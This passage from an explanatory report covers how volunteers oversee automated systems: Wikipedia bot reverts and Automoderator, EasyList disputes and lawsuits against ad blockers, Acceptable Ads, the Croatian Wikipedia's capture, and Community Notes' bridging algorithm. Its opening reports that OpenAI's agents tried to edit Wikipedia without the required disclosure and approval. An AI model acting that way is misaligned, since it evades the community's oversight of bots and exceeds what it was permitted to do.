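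All of this relies on operators disclosing their bots and seeking approval, as Wikipedia's rules require. Greig reported that OpenAI's agents tried to edit Wikipedia in 2026 without that disclosure and approval.

### Do bots fight each other?

Even approved bots can work against each other. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) counted reverts in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. On the English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years, typically about a month apart. The researchers blamed the conflicts on bot owners having no formal way to coordinate.

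The comparison with people overstates how much bots conflicted. Bots make far more edits than people do, and Tsvetkova and colleagues found that reverts make up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. They also found that bots maintaining links between language editions caused most of the conflict, which they believed ended when Wikidata took over those links in 2013.

Geiger and Halfaker argued that most of these reverts were not fights between bots. Addbot, for example, removed 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. That would be the largest bot fight on record if reverts were counted as fights, but the community had approved the clean-up.

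One apparent conflict between bots involved the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Wikipedia keeps alternative titles as separate pages that forward readers to the article. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated one of the forwarding pages to match. Seven months later another editor removed the spaces. A second bot, DarknessBot, then updated the forwarding page again, restoring the exact text that Xqbot had replaced. This counts as a revert by the usual definition, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and the disagreement was between the two editors.

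To find out how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 reverts of one bot by another, made in articles in seven language editions through the end of 2016. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never responded on that page. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the original edit. They sorted the reverts by the wording of the bots' edit summaries and checked random samples by hand. Of all the reverts, 95.8% involved forwarding pages or links between languages. They concluded that at most 4% were real conflicts, and probably about 0.5%.

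Both researchers were longtime Wikipedia contributors and had worked for the Foundation, so they were not neutral about how well Wikipedia governs its bots. But they published their data and code, and anyone can check examples such as the Japan article in Wikipedia's public page histories. Their case is the stronger one, because a revert shows that a page returned to an earlier state but doesn't show why.

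They did find some real conflicts between bots. Two bots formatted certain links differently and reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, before someone pointed out the problem and the developer fixed it. CyberBot II's fault with references caused a faster conflict, in which another bot, AnomieBOT, kept repairing the references and CyberBot II kept breaking them again, with 396 reverts across 15 pages. After several editors complained, CyberBot II's operator switched it off and fixed the fault.

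A single malfunctioning bot can cause more trouble than two bots in conflict. In *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots over three weeks in January 2019. One of them, RonBot, had wrongly marked many American football players as having no declared position. People noticed and asked administrators to stop it. Its operator began repairs two or three days later and used the bot to undo much of the damage. The operator later died, and RonBot was retired.

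### Automoderator

The Wikimedia Foundation built Automoderator for Wikipedias that have no volunteer who can program and run an anti-vandalism bot. According to the Foundation's *Moderator Tools/Automoderator*, it reverts edits based on a machine-learning score, much as ClueBot NG does, but any language edition can ask for it. The Foundation supplies the software and the model, while local administrators switch it on and adjust its settings, including how cautious it should be. By early 2026, eight wikis had it, and on the Spanish Wikipedia it had replaced a volunteer's bot.

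The Foundation compared Automoderator with existing bots to help other communities decide whether to switch. The first results came from the Simple English Wikipedia. Analysts worked out which of 4,508 edits from the last week of January 2026 Automoderator would have reverted, and compared them with the reverts made by the local volunteer-run bot, ChenzwBot. Automoderator would have reverted 87.5% of the edits that ChenzwBot reverted. It would also have reverted many more, since ChenzwBot caught only 4.8% of the edits Automoderator would have reverted.

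That apparent improvement is doubtful because Automoderator would have reverted about 580 edits that week, or 13% of those examined, while people and bots together had reverted only 509. Even if Automoderator had caught all 509, it would also have reverted about 70 edits that nobody else had. The Foundation employee running the comparison doubted that local editors were missing much vandalism, and concluded that the threshold was probably wrong for this wiki. Staff had estimated the threshold from the Indonesian Wikipedia, where they expected about 1% of Automoderator's reverts to be mistakes.

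ChenzwBot's error rate in the comparison was also measured, at 6.2%, counting a revert as a mistake if someone other than the original author undid it. But ChenzwBot made only about 32 reverts that week, so 6.2% is just two edits. On the Romanian Wikipedia, where a bot already used the same model with a stricter threshold, the error rate by the same measure was 1.7%. A volunteer who knew that wiki said the true rate was much higher.

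The volunteer may well be right, because this measure misses every mistake that nobody corrects. An earlier Foundation study on Wikimedia Phabricator may have counted too many mistakes. It found that people undid about 10% of reverts by anti-vandalism bots, but some of those people may have been the vandals. Excluding people who restored their own edits removes the vandals, but also honest newcomers. A better estimate would need volunteers to read a random sample of reverts and decide which were wrong, much as ClueBot NG's volunteers labelled edits to test the bot.

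Mistakes are most likely to go uncorrected on the smallest wikis. Nearly 100 Wikipedias have no administrators of their own. In March 2026, staff and volunteers were preparing to test Automoderator on seven of them, including the Amharic, Somali and Zulu editions. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy Automoderator on 7 small Wikipedias*, the planners tried to allow for the lack of local supervision by choosing wikis with relatively many active editors, so that someone might notice a problem, and by starting with the most cautious setting. They also planned to collect reports of mistakes on a central site, where volunteers from other wikis would see them.

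Automoderator would stop after reverting the same person three times on one page in a day. A volunteer from another wiki could then step in if the person was a vandal. An honest editor might have nobody around to help, but the limit would at least let their fourth attempt stand. About 95% of the edits that Automoderator reverts come from people without an account, and on these seven wikis the message telling them about the revert might be in English.

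## How are disputes settled, and how have volunteer overseers been captured?

An editor whose work a bot wrongly removes can argue the case with other editors, at least on the larger Wikipedias. A company whose advert or web page EasyList blocks has to convince one of the list's four maintainers, and if that fails it can go to court. Both arrangements depend on the people in charge judging honestly. Companies have tried to change the outcome with legal threats and money, and on the Croatian Wikipedia the people in charge did not judge honestly.

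### A ruling or a discussion

In their instructions, EasyList's maintainers ask anyone with a complaint to name the rule and explain why the list's policy doesn't cover the site. They don't accept a company's promise to behave, because the company could break it later. They also refuse to make an exception for one company, because every other company could then ask for the same. The instructions include the line "No, we don't want talk", and the maintainers ignore further emails once they have decided.

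EasyList's maintainers are harshest with advertising companies that keep moving to new domains to get round the list. They block these companies without warning and publish evidence against some of them in a folder called "disputes". Anyone can check that evidence, but a blocked company has no right to a hearing and nobody above the maintainers to appeal to.

EasyList's four maintainers make about 100 changes a day and could hardly debate each one, but their approach is hard on site owners. Digiday's *‘Just four dudes’* describes how dozens of visitors to Autotrader UK, an online car marketplace, couldn't see the cars for sale. Staff traced the fault to EasyList. Fixing it themselves would have meant changing hundreds of thousands of pages, so they asked for an exception on EasyList's forum. One of the list's authors preferred that the company change its own code, and the argument took nearly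 a week to resolve, though maintainers often fix minor errors within hours.

The phrase "four dudes" in the title comes from Marty Kratky-Katz, who complained to Digiday that nobody had elected the maintainers. Kratky-Katz's company, Blockthrough, has a commercial interest because it helps publishers earn money from people who use ad blockers. But the complaint is accurate, and Kratky-Katz also thought that, for anyone who favours ad blocking, it was worth the occasional broken site.

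On Wikipedia, two editors who disagree about an article are expected to discuss it on the article's talk page, using sources and the site's policies. If they can't agree, either can open a "request for comment", which invites other editors to join in. An uninvolved editor may then read the discussion and judge what the consensus is. Administrators can lock the page or block people who keep reverting each other, but they have no special say over its content. On the English Wikipedia, editors also elect an Arbitration Committee, which handles the most serious disputes over behaviour and can ban people, but it also leaves article content to editors.

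This gives the losing side a hearing, but it takes a lot of volunteers' time, and persistent people with weak evidence can wear the others down. It also works only if enough independent editors take part.

### Legal threats

In July 2017, EasyList's maintainers added the domain functionalclam.com to the list. It belonged to Admiral, a company whose software detects ad blockers and can lock readers out of a site until they allow its adverts. Admiral asked for the domain's removal in a GitHub comment, using a new account named "dmcahelper". On 1 August, according to the dates in Plagiarism Today, it sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. GitHub passed the notice to the maintainers, who removed the domain nine days after Admiral sent the notice.

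Most notices under this law allege that somebody has copied a protected work. Admiral instead relied on section 1201, which forbids offering tools for getting around technology that controls access to such works. Admiral (2017) published its reasoning with the notice. Publishers used its software to admit only visitors who met their terms, and functionalclam.com supplied part of that software. Admiral argued that a rule blocking the domain therefore helped people read the articles without permission.

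Techdirt's *How The DMCA's Digital Locks Provision Allowed A Company To Delete A URL* (2017) doubted this argument but did not dismiss it as frivolous. The law covers tools designed mainly for circumvention, and it is hard to see how one domain name in a text file could be such a tool. But Admiral used the domain only to deal with people who block adverts, so blocking it arguably had no purpose other than circumvention. The maintainers complied, so no court had to decide.

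In a statement that appears in AdGuard's *Ad blocking is under attack*, they said they had "no option" because refusing would have put EasyList's whole GitHub repository at risk. They also said that a domain used only for warnings to ad-block users didn't belong on the list anyway. If the second reason is right, the policy already called for the result Admiral got, and the case is weak evidence that a legal threat can overrule volunteers.

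The maintainers gave better evidence in the same statement, saying they had greatly limited the number of new rules against ad-blocker detection because of problems like this one. EasyList's policy now allows such rules, "for legal reasons", only on a few kinds of site, including adult, file-sharing and streaming sites, though it exempts older rules. So companies had changed what the volunteers were willing to block on many sites, even though they had not won a case. Within a day of the removal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered the maintainers help. The maintainers said they would contest any demand to unblock a genuine advertising server.

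Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, sued eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, first under competition law. In 2016 a Cologne court ruled that ad blocking was legal but that eyeo could not charge Axel Springer to let its adverts through, Fortune (2016) reported. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, dismissed the publisher's claim in April 2018, according to DW's *Top German court rules online ad blockers legal* (2018). *German Federal Court*, by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, explains that the court also did not consider the fees an unfair commercial practice. In October 2019 the same court left open whether the fees broke cartel law, Henrich (2020) reports in *Ad blocker could contravene German cartel law*.

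Axel Springer then turned to copyright. It argues that the code of its web pages is a computer program and that Adblock Plus alters the program without permission. When someone opens a page, the browser stores the publisher's file and builds a temporary model from it to display the page. Adblock Plus does not change the file, but its blocking and hiding rules change that model. In 2023 an appeal court in Hamburg rejected the claim, deciding that this affected only how the program ran.

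In *Werbeblocker IV* (31 July 2025), Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the Bundesgerichtshof, set aside the part of the Hamburg judgment about altering a program. The Hamburg judges had assumed for the sake of argument that copyright protected the page's code, without making clear which code they meant. The higher court also found that they had contradicted themselves by writing both that the ad blocker affected only the running of the program and that it overwrote commands and directly changed code. And they had not dealt with Axel Springer's point about bytecode, an intermediate form of code that, according to the publisher, controls the browser. Copyright might protect the bytecode, or code made from it, and an ad blocker might alter the protected code.

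The Federal Court of Justice told the Hamburg court to decide whether the pages contain or produce protected code, and did not itself rule that ad blocking infringes copyright. If they do, and Adblock Plus alters that code, the Hamburg court must also consider whether Axel Springer owns the necessary rights, whether it consented or the law allows the change, and whether eyeo is responsible. *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, notes that making a website public might count as consent to display it with an ad blocker.

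Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a group that campaigns for users' control over software, warns in *Legal Corner* (2025) that a win for Axel Springer could make ad blockers illegal in Germany and threaten other extensions that change web pages. The company eyeo also wants ad blocking to survive, but in *German court decision* it treats the ruling as a request for the same result with a better explanation. The questions left for the Hamburg court suggest that the outcome FSFE fears is possible but several steps away.

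In 2016 a faulty filter-list entry hid some editorial material on one of Axel Springer's sites, and the publisher asked the courts to forbid that as well, though the volunteers are not defendants. A company like eyeo can defend itself for years, but EasyList's maintainers gave in to a single notice in nine days. A ruling against eyeo would probably make them even more cautious.

### Paying to be let through

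Capture occurs when a narrow group, company or faction gains control of an oversight system and uses it for its own ends. A company can capture a filter-list system without editing the list if it controls the extension that applies the list.

Eyeo's Acceptable Ads programme lets some adverts through Adblock Plus, which comes with a list of exceptions for adverts that avoid such things as pop-ups, distracting animation and videos that start by themselves. These exceptions override the rules that EasyList's volunteers write. The programme is on by default, though users can switch it off. According to The Next Web (2015), eyeo disclosed in December 2015 that it charged only participants that gained more than 10 million advert views from the programme. Fortune gives the threshold as 10 million a month. The fee was 30% of the extra revenue.

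A blocked company can therefore avoid arguing with EasyList. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, applied to the Acceptable Ads programme as soon as it discovered that EasyList was blocking its adverts. eyeo let the adverts through a month later, asked for no changes and charged nothing, according to Read the Docs' *Update on Ad Blocking and Acceptable Ads*.

Wladimir Palant, who developed Adblock Plus, defended the programme to MIT Technology Review (2015) as a way out of a fight that neither publishers nor users could win. Online journalism depends on advertising, and somebody has to pay the people who check whether adverts are obnoxious. Palant had considered taking small donations and asking users to switch the blocker off on certain sites before he decided to charge large organisations. eyeo's *The Acceptable Ads Standard* adds that nobody can pay to avoid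 the criteria, that about 90% of participants pay nothing, and that a separate committee publicly announces proposed changes. eyeo also has some evidence that users want a compromise. In a 2023 survey cited in its *Guide to Ad Filtering* (2026), 58% of people who filter adverts were open to unobtrusive ones or neutral about them, and only 20% strongly disliked all adverts.

There is a conflict of interest in eyeo's role, because it enforces the standard and earns more when more adverts from its largest participants get through. Free entry for small sites doesn't remove that conflict, since the money comes from the large ones. Much therefore depends on how well eyeo checks the adverts. NYU Tandon's *Ad blockers may be showing users more problematic ads, study finds* reports that nearly 10% of the adverts shown to underage Adblock Plus users with the programme on broke rules meant to protect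 minors. The researchers identified problematic adverts with an AI model that agreed with human experts only 79% of the time, so their figures are approximate. The result also points to a limit in the criteria Fortune described, which concern how an advert behaves on the page, because an unobtrusive gambling advert can still be illegal to show to a child.

Adblock Plus's co-founder Till Faida told AdExchanger that 99% of users had left Acceptable Ads on. This is weak evidence of approval, because 20% of users in eyeo's own survey strongly disliked all adverts. If both figures applied to the same users, at least 19% would be accepting adverts they strongly dislike. The figures come from different years and possibly different groups of users, so the true share could be smaller. Still, many people probably never look at the setting or don't know it exists.

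This gave eyeo the power to overrule EasyList's maintainers for most Adblock Plus users, and to charge for doing so. Eyeo does not control the maintainers themselves, who can still block whatever their policy covers. Whether this arrangement is capture or a reasonable compromise depends on how much those users knew and on whether eyeo would turn away a large paying advertiser.

### When the extension changes hands

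An extension's owner can also sell it, and browsers normally install the new owner's updates automatically. In 2015 the developer of AdBlock, a popular extension separate from Adblock Plus, sold it to a buyer whose name was kept secret, and AdBlock joined Acceptable Ads. AdBlock's owners later bought uBlock, which then began to let acceptable adverts through too.

Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender fared much worse after their developer sold the Chrome versions in October 2020. The new owners added code that sent information about users' browsing to outside servers. Some users found that their Instagram accounts had "liked" posts they had never seen. Google removed both extensions from its store. A different volunteer maintained the Firefox versions, which stayed safe.

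Checking the filter lists would not have revealed any of this, because the change was in the program that read them. An ad blocker needs permission to see and change nearly every page a person visits, so anyone who buys one gets that access for all its users at once.

### Croatian Wikipedia

A small group took over the Croatian Wikipedia without money or a lawsuit. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* summarises a 2021 Wikimedia Foundation assessment, according to which the group effectively controlled the site from 2011 to 2020. The members appeared to be friends, ideological sympathisers and political allies. They filled articles with far-right bias and historical revisionism, including accounts that played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War.

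The group's administrators did this with their ordinary Wikipedia powers, reverting editors who objected and then blocking or banning them. Blocked editors could no longer argue on talk pages or vote on who should be an administrator, so each block made the next "consensus" easier to reach. The remaining editors could point to discussions that appeared to support them.

All of those edits and blocks stayed in Wikipedia's public records. Croatian newspapers reported the problem in 2013, and the education minister advised students not to rely on the site, but the group kept control for seven more years. Public records help only if somebody with the power to act can read and judge them. Most of the remaining volunteers who could read Croatian either belonged to the group or could not overrule it.

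Editors also complained by opening requests for comment on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the Foundation's projects meet. According to The Signpost (2021), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, the 2021 assessment called this route's "evident failure" a sign of weakness in how the whole movement governs itself. The assessment found no adequate alternative for such a case. According to The Record, the Foundation eventually banned one of the administrators.

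The Serbian Wikipedia is about as large and as old, and faced similar pressure from people with similar aims, but no group captured it in the same way. Language, size and politics therefore can't fully explain the capture. Each community's rules and habits probably mattered, including how easily new people could become administrators and whether editors settled matters by formal procedures or through personal ties.

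Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, studied 683 wikis to test the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's theory that democratic organisations come under the control of a few people as they expand. They found that as wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators also became more active on the pages where contributors discuss how to run the site, and they reverted more work by other experienced contributors.

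Concentrating power in a few long-serving administrators makes a wiki easier to capture, because a faction has fewer people to win over or drive out. The volunteers who join as a wiki grows won't necessarily correct that. This doesn't mean most large wikis end up like the Croatian one. A few long-serving administrators may protect a wiki well, and they may revert more edits because there is more to protect.

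### When leaving works

Anyone unhappy with how volunteers run a project can usually copy it. EasyList's licences let people change and republish its rules, and Wikipedia's text comes with similar rights. In theory, the threat of a rival version discourages the people in charge from abusing their position.

Leaving has worked best when the project needed the labour of those who left. In 2002 most of the active editors on the Spanish Wikipedia moved to a copy called Enciclopedia Libre, largely because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Edgar Enyedy, who led the departure, credits it with keeping Wikipedia free of adverts. The Spanish Wikipedia eventually recovered and overtook the copy.

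Ad blockers have changed leaders in the same way. Adblock Plus began as a copy of Adblock after the original's owner had largely abandoned it, and EasyList came to serve the new extension. In 2015 Raymond Hill handed uBlock, which he had created, to another developer, but he soon continued the work in a copy, uBlock Origin. By the time of Digiday's article, uBlock Origin had more than 15 million users and AdBlock owned the original uBlock. The old name still had some value, though, since Digiday confused the two and had to publish a correction.

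A person who switches from Adblock Plus to uBlock Origin escapes Acceptable Ads but still depends on EasyList. uBlock Origin's maintainers apply EasyList's policies in *uAssets*, the repository for the extension's own lists, and prefer to have faults fixed in EasyList itself. More than a dozen other lists build on EasyList. EasyList's maintainers therefore have little reason to fear a rival list, unless those running it can also find people willing to make a hundred changes a day.

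The programmer Paul Butler tested this after the Admiral dispute with *BarbBlock*, a list of domains whose owners had used legal threats to get them removed from other lists. Butler promised to contest any takedown notice and hoped that a large enough audience would discourage companies from sending them. *BarbBlock*'s Firefox page shows 15 users, not counting anyone who subscribes through an ad blocker or uses the Chrome version. EasyList still limits its rules "for legal reasons". The copy was free and legal to make, and it solved the problem for those who installed it, but most people had no reason to know that one domain was missing from their list.

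Contributors to Community Notes can't leave in this way because X controls the posts, and X's owner also runs the largest AI note writer. Croatian editors could leave to write for the English or Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia. But a student who looked up the war in Croatian would still find the captured site, under the name and logo of an encyclopedia that people trusted. Each editor who left also strengthened the administrators' majority.

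## How does Community Notes decide which notes the public sees?

Community Notes shows the public a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. X's software works out who usually disagrees by comparing how people rated earlier notes. The rule is meant to stop one side from winning as a faction could on the Croatian Wikipedia, where blocking the people who disagreed produced a "consensus".

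### From a request to a published note

Suppose someone posts a six-year-old photograph of a flooded airport and says it shows this morning's storm. Any X user can request a note on the post. If enough people do, X alerts its "top writers", contributors whose earlier notes often earned helpful status (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, 2026). Contributors can also write a note without a request. *Request a Note* (2025) found that 53.6% of requested posts had received at least one note, and that political posts had 28.6% lower odds of getting one than other posts.

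Contributors need an X account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual status. The writer of the airport note would explain that the photograph is old and link to a page where it appeared six years ago.

Other contributors then rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings", and X's software considers it for display after five ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme for X's parent company, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to earn helpful status. Everyone on X can then see it under the post. Further ratings can remove it until its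 status locks, when the note is two weeks old. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) explains that contributors also write notes defending posts, but the public never sees these.

### Why a majority is not enough

In the early pilot, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group of like-minded people could reach that threshold on their own, and they might rate a misleading note as helpful because it confirmed what they already believed. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that contributors tended to rate notes by political opponents as unhelpful, so the result could depend on which side happened to rate the note.

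Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the bridging algorithm that Twitter adopted instead. It treats each rating as a number, with 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful" ("somewhat helpful" now counts as 0.5), and tries to predict that number from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
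- i_u is the leniency of rater u, which is positive for someone who likes most notes and negative for a harsh rater.
- i_n is the score of note n, meaning how helpful people find it after the model has allowed for their leniency and their viewpoints.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints, with zero in the middle. Their product is positive if both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

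The software is not given raters' political views. It adjusts all the values together until its predictions come as close as possible to the real ratings, which places people who rate the same notes similarly near each other on the line. Which side is positive is arbitrary. Research in 13 countries found that the line broadly matches the left-right divide (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026, *Two Fault Lines*).

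In the version that Wojcik and colleagues described, a note gets "helpful" status if i_n is at least 0.40 and "not helpful" status if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

### A worked example

Suppose that μ is 0.4, that every rater has average leniency, so i_u is 0, and that the raters sit at +0.5 and −0.5 on the line. Both sides rate the airport note 1. Ignoring some penalty terms for now, the model has to satisfy

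1 = 0.4 + i_n + 0.5 f_n

1 = 0.4 + i_n − 0.5 f_n

The only solution is i_n = 0.6 and f_n = 0. The note's score is above 0.40, so the public sees it.

If the raters at +0.5 give a note about an election a 1 and the raters at −0.5 give it a 0, the left side of the second equation becomes 0, and the solution is i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 1. The model attributes most of the first group's high rating to the note suiting their side, and the note stays hidden.

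The size of each group makes no difference here. If ninety raters at +0.5 like the note and ten at −0.5 don't, the same two equations apply and i_n is still 0.1. With 90% support, the note would have appeared under the pilot's rule.

The penalty terms matter most when only one side has rated a note. If five raters at +0.5 all rate a note 1 and nobody else rates it, the model has only the first equation, which many pairs of values satisfy. The note might be good (i_n = 0.6, f_n = 0) or merely partisan (i_n = 0.1, f_n = 1). To choose between them, the software minimizes the sum of the prediction error and a penalty for large values. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of μ, of each rater's leniency and of each note's score, but only 0.03 times the square of each position on the line. Explaining a rating by viewpoint therefore adds a smaller penalty than explaining it by quality.

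With the raters' values held fixed, the best fit for the five ratings is i_n of about 0.26 and f_n of about 0.66, so the note stays hidden. More favorable ratings from the same side would hardly raise its score. If both penalties were 0.03, i_n would be about 0.48, and the note would appear even though only one side supported it.

The penalties also pull values towards zero when there is little data, which keeps the model from placing a new rater far to one side because of a few ratings. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the model therefore treats newcomers as neutral, and neutral raters have the most influence on a note's score. People trying to manipulate the system can exploit this.

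In the 2022 version, the software then removed raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of all raters and ratings, and the software then recalculated the scores. X has since added a rule that f_n must be within 0.5 of zero, as well as other models, including some for particular topics and groups of users. Wojcik and colleagues made the test strict because they thought showing a bad note would do more harm than missing a good one.

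### Are the published notes accurate, and do they work?

The algorithm measures whether different people find a note helpful, not whether it is true. The best-known check on accuracy is a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is a good result on a subject that had attracted a lot of misinformation. But notes on breaking news may well be less accurate, because someone writing about an explosion that happened an hour ago doesn't have the large body of published research that exists on vaccines.

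Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what people believe. In December 2021 they surveyed 7,387 Twitter users from outside the programme, showed them posts that contributors had flagged, and chose at random who would also see a note. People who saw notes picked by the new type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note, and those who saw notes picked by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Republicans found the new algorithm's choices more helpful by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about 3.

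The team also used that survey to choose its algorithm, which tends to make the chosen algorithm look more effective than it is. In a second survey in April 2022, with 15,935 people and new notes, the reduction was 26%. This is probably the safer estimate, although the new notes could include some that scored slightly too low for publication.

Twitter then ran an experiment on its own site, again choosing at random which users would see notes. Users who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Because the users were chosen at random, this is strong evidence that a note changes what an individual reader does. The result doesn't measure how much a note reduces a post's overall spread, since each prevented repost also prevents later ones.

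Other researchers have estimated how notes affect spread by studying posts that received them in the ordinary way. Slaughter and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. They compared each post with a "synthetic control", a combination of posts without notes used to estimate what would have happened without the note. Chuai and colleagues found an average reduction of 62%, and that a note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103%. Nobody assigned these notes at random, so the estimates depend on how good the comparisons are, but they agree in direction with Twitter's experiment.

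Displaying a note also increased anger in the replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review. The effects were larger on political posts.

### Why delay limits the benefit

A note can only affect people who see the post after the note appears. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study by Renault and others in which notes cut reposts by nearly half but took 15 hours on average to appear. By then, a post had typically reached 80% of its eventual audience. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it reduces the total audience by only about 10%, though this calculation is rough because reposts and audience aren't the same thing. Martin Saveski, who worked on the study by Slaughter and colleagues, told CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) that "the sooner a note is attached", the better the chance of reducing engagement.

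Razuvayevskaya and colleagues measured the delay for notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. Half of the posts that received a helpful note had one within 15.3 hours, but the average was 65.7 hours because some notes took far longer. Professional fact-checkers can take up to four days on average, so they are not obviously faster.

Much of this time passes before anyone writes a note. On health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. Goyal and colleagues' method, which needs fewer ratings, could shorten only the second wait. AI note writers may shorten the first, as long as enough people are available to rate their notes.

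X has also tried to speed up the verdicts. In November 2025, after public criticism of the delays, it announced a trial of a new way to combine ratings, according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Any such change has to balance speed against accuracy, because a score based on six ratings is less reliable than one based on sixty.

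### How many notes never appear

Most notes never get a verdict. The figures below come from different periods and leave out different notes, so the rows don't show a trend.

| Notes counted | Helpful | Not helpful | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.6 million notes, January 2021 to January 2025 (Mohammadi and colleagues) | 8.3% | 4.0% | 87.7% |
| All 1.8 million notes, to July 2025 (Razuvayevskaya and colleagues) | 11.5% with either verdict | | 88.5% |
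| 2.3 million notes with at least 5 ratings, to June 2026 (Andreou and Sirivianos) | 10.85% | – | – |
| Notes by people in June 2026 that had at least 10 ratings or a verdict (Miller and colleagues) | 10.4% | 9.0% | about 81% |

Notes with fewer than five ratings can't earn helpful status, so the helpful share of all notes in 2026 was probably below 10.85%. Among posts with at least one proposed note, the share that ever had a helpful one was only slightly higher, at 13.55% in the first four years.

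Some of the nine in ten notes that the public never sees are wrong or badly written, and contributors use many others to argue. Among posts with more than one note, 69% had notes that disagreed about whether the post was misleading. Contributors often write "NNN", for "note not needed", under a post they consider an opinion. A note written only to answer another note may serve its purpose even if the public never sees it.

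Many notes also fail because too few people rate them. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of unresolved notes had fewer than ten ratings. The immediate problem for these notes is review capacity, so relaxing the requirement for agreement would help only if X also accepted fewer ratings. Volunteers also spread their effort unevenly. Donald Trump's post of a police mugshot in August 2023 received 90 notes, more than any other post in the first four years, and none of them had reached helpful status when Mohammadi and colleagues wrote their paper. Ratings may have been split among so many notes, although raters would have disagreed about a post like that anyway.

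The requirement for agreement is most likely to keep a note hidden when its subject divides people politically. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted notes by topic using keywords, mostly English ones. X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams and fraud, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. Nearly everyone dislikes scams, so a warning about one easily wins support from both sides. A false claim about an election can do more damage, but the people it favours have a reason to reject the correction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that the public never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election, according to Mohammadi and colleagues.

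The rule that makes it hard for one party to publish notes against the other also keeps some election notes from being published. X could publish more election notes by lowering the required score, but it would also publish more notes that only one side believes.

### People who disagree about something other than politics

The model places everyone on one line, but people can share a political position and still disagree about whether to trust a health agency or a newspaper. Suppose a note cites official vaccine statistics. On both the left and the right, people who trust the agency rate the note 1, and people who distrust the agency rate it 0. If these four groups are the same size, each political side is split in half. The worked example's model then gives the note i_n = 0.1 and f_n = 0, the same values it would give a note that half of the raters happened to like. The model cannot record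 that the people who liked the note all trust the agency.

Andreou and Sirivianos looked for such a second division by fitting the basic model with two lines instead of one to 212.9 million ratings from X's June 2026 data release. Adding lines always lets a model fit its own data more closely, so they tested it on ratings they had kept out of the fit. On a later, smaller set of ratings, the typical error fell from 0.309 with one line to 0.290 with two, but only to 0.289 with three. When they shuffled the ratings at random, a two-line model predicted no better than one with no lines.

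They also checked that the second line wasn't just a record of which topics people rate. They worked out raters' positions without using any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings of notes on these two subjects. The second line reduced the prediction errors more than the first line did. So a person's ratings of notes about, say, climate and immigration help predict how they will rate a note about vaccines, even after accounting for their politics.

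The researchers interpret the second line as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. That interpretation is less certain than the line's existence, because they had no direct measure of trust and part of the pattern reflects differences between regions or languages.

The second division, over attitudes to institutions, is closely related to which notes appear. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided raters politically, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the centre of the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. This leaves out people who agree across party lines because they share an attitude to institutions, since raters with the opposite attitude outweigh them.

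To publish these notes, X would have to change its rule as well as add a second line to its model. In the vaccine example, a second line would put the note at 1 on the scale of trust, but i_n would still be 0.1. Andreou and Sirivianos found that these notes also scored low in both models with real ratings. X could publish notes that bridge either division, which would show more notes but include some that many people reject. Or it could require notes to bridge both, which would be even stricter than the present rule.

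Goyal and colleagues defend using a single line, or dimension, because one dimension explains more than 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. They also argue that a model with more dimensions may fit noise rather than opinion, since a typical rater has scored fewer than 1% of all notes. Wojcik and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2022, when they had only about 124,000 usable ratings, but they expected to add dimensions as the programme grew. The new tests largely resolve the concern about noise, at least for a second dimension. Congress may also be a poor guide to how X's raters disagree, because its members vote in parties and the raters come from many countries.

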